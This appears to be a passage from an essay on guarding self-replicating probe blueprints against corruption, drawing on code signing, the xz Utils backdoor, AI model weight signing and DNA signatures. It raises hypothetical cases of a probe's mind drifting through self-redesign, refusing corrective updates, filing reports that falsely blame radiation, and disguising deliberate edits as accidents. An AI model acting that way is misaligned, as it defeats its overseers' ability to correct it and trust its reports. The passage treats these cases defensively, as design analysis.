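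A blueprint with a valid signature may also be out of date. After the authority fixes a dangerous flaw, the flawed version still has its old signature, and a rival could send it out again. To prevent this, Qin and colleagues had robots refuse anything below a minimum version number, which stopped 966 of 1,000 attempts. The other 34 got through because the version numbers were formatted irregularly, with extra spaces for example. A probe's builders could avoid that particular mistake by storing the version as a plain number of fixed length inside the signed file.

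### Letting probes approve their own redesigns

The probe knows which metals are available locally and which parts keep failing, and it can test a repair immediately. It also doesn't depend on an authority that may have disappeared, changed its aims or lost its key over thousands of years. If the builders trust the probe's mind to run a factory and choose where to send its offspring, it may seem inconsistent not to let it change a part such as a valve.

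But small changes accumulate, even though each might have looked cautious when it was approved. If each generation makes one redesign that preserves 99.9% of its parent's design, about 37% of the original is left after 1,000 generations, and practically nothing after 20,000.

This repeats the recomputing mistake with goals and judgment instead of bits. If each probe judges a redesign by standards that came from its parent's redesign, no generation compares anything with the original. The equivalent of carrying the digest forward is to carry an unaltered copy of the original mind and have it judge each redesign against the original design. This would limit drift. For instance, the rule could be that no design may differ from the original by more than 5%, however many generations have passed.

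The original mind may not understand a much more advanced successor. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, and using many testers with more computing power to check its decisions. This helps with a single step, but after hundreds of steps, the testers that can understand the newest design are products of earlier redesigns, and the original mind has to trust their judgment.

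The builders could set a different policy for each part of the blueprint. For example, they could forbid changes to the goals, the offspring limit and the check itself, require distant approval for a new engine, and let each probe choose its own wiring. Each part would have its own digest and its own rule for replacing that digest. But the parts interact. A probe that may freely redesign its factory can design one that doesn't enforce the offspring limit, without changing the file that contains the limit. The builders would therefore also have to forbid changes to everything that enforces a fixed rule, which could be a large part of the machine.

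### The xz Utils backdoor

Approval by an authority works only if the authority is honest and careful. In 2024, a harmful change went out in an official, validly signed release of XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that many Linux systems rely on.

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the attack. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements in 2021. In 2022, another account complained about slow progress and pressured the maintainer, Lasse Collin, who ran the project as an unpaid hobby. By December, Jia Tan could apparently approve changes alone. In 2023, Jia Tan asked a Google service that automatically tests open-source software to switch off a feature the backdoor would later need. The service's software labelled the request ready to accept, because it came from a recognized maintainer.

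In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the project, disguised as test data, and released a new version. The backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands on affected servers without logging in. According to Tukaani's *XZ backdoor* (2024), Collin's own statement, Jia Tan created and signed the release files, so their signatures were valid. Qin and colleagues conclude that no signature check at installation could have given grounds to refuse the file.

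The program's behaviour exposed the backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports investigating after a debugging tool found memory errors and logins became slow, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund found that the backdoor began by replacing the code that chooses which CRC routine the program will use, so it had taken over part of the program's error checking.

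Comparing the release files with the public source code could have exposed part of the attack, because the script that activated the backdoor was only in the release files. Lins and colleagues recommend *reproducible builds*, in which anyone can process the public source and get a file with the same digest as the release. The builders of a probe could require several teams to generate the blueprint independently from readable design files, and sign it only if all the digests agree. This would catch a change made between review and signing. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which Qin and colleagues also discuss, intruders made such a change in a company's build system, and about 18,000 customers received the signed result. Reproducible builds wouldn't catch a harmful feature that was already in the design files and that every reviewer missed.

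Requiring several signatures would also help. Qin and colleagues tested a rule that needs two valid signatures out of three, and argue that it would have forced Jia Tan to steal a second key or get a second person to approve the release. Three signatures take only 1,200 bytes. But the rule is useless if the other signers approve without checking what they sign, and an attacker who spent more than two years gaining the trust of one maintainer might be patient enough to do the same with another.

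Probes could wait before adopting an update. Freund's warning came about five weeks after the first bad release. If home sends a warning five weeks after a bad update, every probe receives it five weeks after the update, whatever the distance. A 200-year wait would therefore give the authority 200 years to discover a mistake, and would add little to the 2,000 years a distant probe may already have waited. Waiting won't help if the attacker also controls the transmitter.

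The probe's mind could inspect the update as well. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a meeting about government software security, describes participants' view that users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, whereas users of open-source software can trust the code and the process behind it. Similarly, a probe that receives readable design files can examine the design instead of relying only on trust in the sender. However, a mind that can refuse a harmful update can also refuse one meant to correct the mind itself.

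### Signing the weights of AI models

AI developers already face a version of this problem. Google (2025) describes models as an "uninspectable collection of weights" that an attacker could tamper with. Since 2025, some developers have signed their models.

The main project comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Its leader, Mihai Maruseac, explains in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the developer computes a digest of the model during or just after training and signs the result. Users can then verify that they have the same files. Version 1.0 appeared in April 2025 and version 1.1 around October 2025. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a site for sharing models, has worked with the project to sign models on upload and verify them on its servers. As of July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checking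 by the programs that load models, such as PyTorch, as future work.

Some users check a model once, store it where nobody can alter it, and trust it from then on. A probe couldn't safely do this, because radiation can change even memory that nobody can edit.

Signing shows who released a model and that the files haven't changed since, but not that the model is safe. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged one another's work by altering a half-trained model, so that training resumed from the bad version. A digest computed at the end of training would match the sabotaged model. The project's next major version is meant to include signed statements about a model's history, such as which earlier model it came from and how it scored on a test. Similar records could accompany a redesigned blueprint, but they would be only as reliable as the people or probes that signed them.

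If a probe's mind learns, its working weights soon stop matching any signed digest. Offspring that receive those weights inherit a mind that no distant authority has examined. The probe could give them the signed original weights instead, but these contain nothing it has learned. It could pass on that knowledge separately, as maps and notes, though reading them might change the offspring's mind too.

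## Deciding whether a failed check was an accident or an edit

A parent probe should refuse a copy that fails its check, whether radiation damaged the file or somebody edited it, but what the parent does next depends on the cause. After an accident, it can restore the damaged part from a good copy and keep trusting the source of the bad one. After an edit, it should stop accepting copies from that source, warn other probes and re-examine whatever the source supplied earlier. The source might be a neighbouring probe, a distant authority or the parent's own controlling mind.

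If the parent mistakes an edit for an accident, the editor is free to try again. The opposite mistake may lead the parent to cut itself off from an uncompromised neighbour that holds the only other good copy within light-years.

### Examining the failed copy

The parent should save the failed copy before it tries again, because writing a new copy over it would destroy the evidence. It can then investigate in five steps:

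1. Rule out a false alarm. The parent recomputes the digest on separate equipment and compares its reference value with any other stored copies of that value.
2. Compare the failed copy, bit by bit, with one that passes the check.
3. Count the changed bits and note where they are, both in the file and in the physical memory.
4. Work out what the changed parts do, and whether the altered blueprint would still produce a working probe.
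5. See which checks the copy passed and which it failed.

Some common results point fairly clearly to one cause:

| What the comparison shows | More likely cause |
|---|---|
| One flipped bit in an unremarkable place | Accident |
| A run of wrong bits, or wrong bits on the same chip or wire | Accident |
| Swapped, missing or repeated blocks | Accident |
| Several changes that fit together | Edit |
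| A useful change, plus about 16 flips among 32 neighbouring unused bits | Edit with a forged CRC-32 |

Changes that fit together, such as a wider pipe with matching fittings and valves, could come from a single flipped bit if the blueprint calculates all their sizes from one stored diameter. The parent therefore has to compare the stored bits as well as the finished designs.

The last row has about 16 flips because forging a CRC-32 uses 32 spare bits, and on average half of them differ from the original.

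If the altered design still works, that is stronger evidence of a deliberate edit when more bits have changed. Suppose that only 3% of the blueprint is in active use, as Ellery and Eiben say of the human genome. A single random flip would then miss the active part 97% of the time, so a blueprint that still works after one change is not suspicious. But 100 random flips would all miss the active part only about 5% of the time, and 1,000 would all miss it about once in 17 trillion trials. A blueprint that still works after 1,000 changes is therefore suspicious, unless its active part tolerates a lot of damage.

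An old block left by a failed write can also look like an edit, because it works, passes its own CRC and may differ from the new block in several related ways. The parent should also compare a suspicious block with earlier approved versions. If one matches exactly, a failed write is a plausible explanation, though a rival might also have restored the old version to bring back a known flaw.

### A copy that passes its CRC but fails its hash

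An editor can forge a CRC but not a good cryptographic hash, so we would expect an editor who hid a change as well as possible to leave a copy that passes its CRC check but fails its hash check.

Bayes' rule shows how suspicious the parent should be:

odds of an edit afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | edit) / P(evidence | accident)

P(evidence | edit) is the probability of seeing this evidence if there was an edit. Suppose that among changed copies there is one edit for every million accidents, and that editors always make the CRC match. Patternless damage passes a 32-bit CRC with probability 2⁻³², so the odds become

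(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 2⁻³²) ≈ 4,300

or about 4,300 to 1 in favour of an edit. The same result comes from counting cases. In the earlier galaxy-wide example, accidents damage about 100 million copies, so there would be about 100 edits. All 100 edits pass the CRC, but the expected number of accidents that pass is only 0.023.

This assumes the damage happened after someone computed the CRC. If it happened earlier, as it did inside Twitter's faulty switch, the CRC will match. Suppose one accident in 10,000 happens this way. Then about 10,000 of the 100 million accidents pass the CRC, compared with 100 edits, and the odds of an edit fall from near certainty to about 1 to 100.

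The initial odds matter as much, and one edit per million accidents is only an illustration. If a probe's mind has a one in 10,000 chance of redesigning its offspring, and accidents damage one copy in 1,000, the initial odds are one edit per 10 accidents.

| Odds of an edit beforehand | No CRCs recomputed | One accident in 10,000 happens before the CRC is recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 4,300 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
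| 1 to 10 | 430 million to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

Probes that pass on the builders' original CRCs unchanged stay in the middle column, where the evidence is much stronger. This is another reason not to recompute the CRCs.

A copy that fails both checks provides less new information, because the cause was already probably an accident. If nine in ten editors would forge the CRC, a failed CRC cuts the odds of an edit by a factor of about ten, for example from one in a million to one in ten million.

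The location of a flipped bit can also be evidence. Among the 100 million damaged copies, the expected number with a random flip in the eight bits that store the offspring limit is about 0.0008. If one edit in 1,000 flips a single bit there, the expected number of such edits is 0.1, so a single flip there is more than 100 times as likely to be an edit as an accident.

However, an imaginative investigator can think of a motive for flipping almost any bit, so the builders should list the sensitive bits before launch. The list also has to be short. If it contains a million bits, accidents will flip a listed bit about 100 times across the galaxy, which is as many times as the 100 editors would if each of them chose a bit on the list.

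The parent doesn't need to be sure that the blueprint was edited before it acts. Even if the odds of an edit against an accident are 1 to 100, it should distrust the source if trusting an editor would do more than 100 times as much harm as cutting off an honest supplier.

### One flipped bit on Voyager 2

Nobody has yet had to investigate a changed probe blueprint, but engineers have diagnosed a change in a spacecraft's memory. On 22 April 2010, Voyager 2, then 13.8 billion kilometres from Earth, began sending science data in a pattern that its controllers couldn't decode. *Engineers Diagnosing Voyager 2 Data System* (2010), a series of notices from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission, describes how engineers found the cause.

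Status data showed that the spacecraft was basically healthy and that the problem was in the computer that formats data for transmission. The engineers switched the spacecraft to sending only engineering data. On 12 May, a full readout of that computer's memory showed that a single bit had changed from 0 to 1. The engineers made the same change on a computer at JPL, and the result matched the spacecraft's data. They sent a command to reset the bit on 19 May, and properly formatted science data resumed on 23 May.

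According to Clark (2010), in *Managers optimistic Voyager 2 can be restored to duty*, the project scientist, Ed Stone, had already guessed that one or two bits had flipped. The readout then located the change, and the test on the ground showed that this change alone was enough to explain the symptoms. A probe could run the same test by simulating the altered part of its blueprint.

JPL's notices don't give a cause for the flipped bit in Voyager 2's memory. *Update on Voyager 2 status* (Lakdawalla, 2010) explains that a cosmic ray sometimes gets past a spacecraft's shielding and changes a bit in its memory. That is a likely explanation, but a worn memory cell or a deliberate command could have left the same evidence, although nobody had any apparent reason to send such a command. The engineers could repair the memory without knowing the cause.

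### 4,096 extra votes in Belgium

An election is a harder case, because many people have a motive to change the result. In Belgium's election of 18 May 2003, one candidate in Schaerbeek, a district of Brussels, appeared to have more personal votes than their whole party list. That is impossible, because every vote for a candidate also counts for the list.

The Collège d'experts, a panel that Belgium's parliaments had appointed to monitor electronic voting, describes the investigation in its *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003). The investigators traced the error to one polling station, where voters had recorded their choices on magnetic cards that officials could count again. The recount removed the error and differed from the first count by exactly 4,096 votes.

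Computers store a count in binary, and the 13th bit from the right is worth 2¹², so flipping it from 0 to 1 adds exactly 4,096 votes. Only 13 of the whole numbers from 1 to 4,096 are powers of two, so an error of random size in that range would be a power of two only about 0.3% of the time.

The panel found no instruction in the program that could have produced the extra votes. The programs at the polling stations it had inspected on election day were bit-for-bit identical to the reference versions whose source code it had analysed. Tests on the affected station's computer found no hardware fault, and the panel couldn't reproduce the error. It concluded that a spontaneous bit flip had very probably caused the extra votes.

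This conclusion comes from ruling out other explanations, and deliberately changing that bit would have produced the same number. But a cheat would be unlikely to choose such an obviously impossible total. Together with the size of the error and the clean program, that is good evidence for an accident.

The panel also noted that the software had no second count or cross-check. If the fifth bit had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained 16 votes, and probably nobody would have noticed. The magnetic cards made the correction possible because they were a separate record that the faulty counter hadn't altered.

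An investigator who uses this clue on a blueprint should compare the bits, not just subtract the numbers. Changing the offspring limit from 2 to 4 gives a difference of 2, a power of two, but it flips two bits (010 becomes 100).

### Digital signatures written into DNA

The closest working equivalent of a signed blueprint in a replicator is a signed plasmid. A *plasmid* is a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply and that engineers use to give cells new genes. Jean Peccoud's group at Colorado State University writes digital signatures into the plasmids' DNA.

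*Synthesizing DNA Molecules with Identity-based Digital Signatures to Prevent Malicious Tampering*, by Kar, Ray and colleagues, describes a way to sign a plasmid's DNA. The designer's software computes a SHA-256 digest of the plasmid's sequence and signs it with a private key tied to the designer's public researcher number. It then translates the signature into the DNA letters A, C, G and T, and adds identification numbers and a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code. The laboratory makes this extra DNA and inserts it where it won't interrupt a useful part of the plasmid. Anyone who receives the plasmid can read its DNA and check the signature.

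False alarms are a particular problem with plasmids because a plasmid is a ring, so the reading machine can start anywhere, and it can read either of the two strands. A plasmid with *N* letters therefore has 2*N* correct readings, and an ordinary digest would differ for nearly all of them. The software avoids this by using the inserted signature to find an agreed starting point, and it can find the markers around the signature even if they have mutated slightly. *SEGUID v2* addresses the related problem of computing check values for circular and double-stranded sequences.

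The error-correcting code is there because mutations are common and a replacement sample is expensive to make and ship. It can repair substituted letters, up to a limit the designer chooses in advance, and it shows where they were. The recipient can then decide whether a mutation has damaged a valuable part of the plasmid or can be ignored. Investigating a probe's blueprint also involves locating the changes and judging their effects.

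In *Cryptographic approaches to authenticating synthetic DNA sequences*, Berezin, Peccoud and colleagues report that the first signatures were 512 letters long and that a different signature method shortened them to 164. The error-correcting code takes 32 letters and repairs two errors, and more than two changes make the signature invalid. In laboratory tests, the signature didn't affect the bacteria's growth, their antibiotic resistance or the function of a test gene. *Securing the exchange of synthetic genetic constructs using digital signatures* reports that, without a reference sequence, the software could identify a plasmid and its author and check the plasmid's integrity.

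The group's newer plasmids also carry notes about their own contents. According to *Self-Documenting Plasmids*, users can read these notes without knowing which plasmid they have. The plasmids still multiply in bacteria and produce a fluorescent protein in mammalian cells. GenoFAB, a company that helped develop them, announced the publication in 2025.

A failed signature check doesn't show why it failed. Kar and colleagues list four possibilities: the designer assembled the plasmid carelessly, someone changed it maliciously, it mutated, or someone put the wrong label on the tube. Investigators would have to tell these apart with other evidence, such as the number and position of the changes.

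The bacteria also don't check the signature before they divide. A mutated plasmid keeps multiplying until a person reads its DNA, whereas a probe that fails its check is supposed to stop before it builds anything. The experiments show that a replicator can carry a signature through copying without harm, but they don't test a replicator that stops when the check fails.

### Finding the changes without a good copy

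A probe light-years from the only good copy of its blueprint would benefit from locating changes by itself. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this for a bacterium's 4.5-million-letter genome in *Self-authenticating genomic materials in Escherichia coli via advanced genome signatures*.

Cells read genes in three-letter words, and several words can stand for the same protein building block, so a gene can be spelled in many ways without changing its protein. The researchers store their signature in the choice of spellings, so it takes up no extra DNA.

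To compute it, a program moves along the genome and reads small groups of letters with fixed gaps between them, such as those at positions 0, 1 and 3. The positions come from a *Golomb ruler*, a set of marks in which every pair is a different distance apart. Each group contributes to one of the values stored in the signed gene.

If a letter changes, several recomputed values no longer match the stored ones. The program traces each mismatch back to the letters that could have caused it and scores every letter. The changed letter usually scores high because it could have caused several of the mismatches. The program then tries corrections, starting with the highest-scoring letters, until the values match again.

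When Wang and colleagues simulated a mutation at every position in turn, the changed letter was among the 1,000 most suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. They also built living bacteria with signatures in ten essential genes, and the bacteria grew normally. In a simulated version with 100 signed genes, they located and corrected 700 substituted letters in about 137 hours.

Inserted and deleted letters were harder to correct because they shift every letter after them. In another simulation, the program corrected 97 substitutions and ten insertions or deletions, but failed on a stretch of about 118,000 letters that contained 53 substitutions and 50 insertions or deletions. It still recovered about 97% of the genome.

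Wang and colleagues' claim that nobody can tamper with the data once they are in the genes seems too strong. By their figures, the part that identifies a signed gene gives a false match about once in 2³² cases. That is ample protection against mutation, but an editor who could run the program might search through that many versions for one that matches. A secret key would prevent this search only until someone read the key from a probe.

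### Telling engineered DNA from natural DNA

A signature helps only if the designer added one. Biologists sometimes have to decide whether unsigned DNA is natural or engineered. A probe might face a similar problem with a strange blueprint if no trusted copy remains.

One method looks for parts that engineers commonly use. *DNA signatures for detecting genetic engineering in bacteria* searched for short sequences that appear in artificial *vectors*, the standard DNA carriers engineers use to move genes, but not in natural DNA. (These "signatures" are unrelated to cryptographic ones.) It found candidate signatures for nearly all the vectors. The method couldn't work for a few that were too similar to natural plasmids. The paper warns that someone could evade detection by starting from such natural plasmids.

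The method recognizes familiar tools but can't detect intention. In a probe's blueprint, it might catch an editor who pasted in part of a known design from another line of probes, but it would miss one who changed a single number.

Designers can make recognition easier by leaving marks. Berezin and colleagues describe a synthetic bacterial genome with four *watermarks*, sequences its makers added to distinguish it from the natural version. But a watermark doesn't depend on the rest of the DNA, so it stays intact when someone changes a gene elsewhere. *On DNA Signatures, Their Dual-Use Potential for GMO Counterfeiting* explains that a signature has to cover the whole message so that any alteration invalidates it. It adds that a plasmid can be compared with an authenticated sequence because the plasmid's sequence can be assumed to stay fixed. Builders would lose that advantage if they let each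 probe vary its design.

Berezin and colleagues report that researchers are also training machine-learning systems to predict which laboratory or other source unsigned DNA came from. After a failed check, such a system could help identify a source to investigate. Its prediction would be further evidence to weigh with Bayes' rule, using the system's error rate.

### Edits that look like accidents

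Every clue depends on deliberate edits looking different from accidents, and a capable editor can learn what accidents look like. Biologists already disguise deliberate changes for honest reasons. *A covert authentication and security solution for GMOs* describes ownership marks for genetically modified organisms, written in DNA that closely follows the host's natural preferences among equivalent spellings. Berezin and colleagues describe another method that hides marks where the DNA varies naturally, so there is no obvious insert to find.

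A deliberate edit to a blueprint can be easy to disguise as an accident. In binary, 2 is 00000010 and 3 is 00000011, so an editor can raise the offspring limit from 2 to 3 by flipping one bit. The editor can leave the CRC uncorrected, so that the check fails as it would after an accident, and flip a few unrelated bits to draw attention away from the important one. Examining the file could not then prove that the change was deliberate.

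A copy disguised this way still fails the hash check, so a working parent will reject it. But the parent classifies the failure as radiation damage and continues to accept copies from the same source, which gives the editor another chance. Eventually, one of those copies may reach a probe whose checking equipment has failed.

The parent can limit this by judging a source on its record as well as on each copy. If accidents damage one copy in 1,000, a source that supplies three bad copies in a row is either dishonest or badly broken, and the parent should stop using it either way. Probes should also send one another their failed copies, because two copies with flips in the same eight bits of a terabit file are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Sending the files instead of just a report matters most when the suspect is a probe's own mind, which could write a report that falsely blames a cosmic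 ray.

A patient editor could still avoid attention. At that rate, a line of probes would produce about 20 accidentally damaged copies over 20,000 generations, and one deliberate change among them would not stand out.
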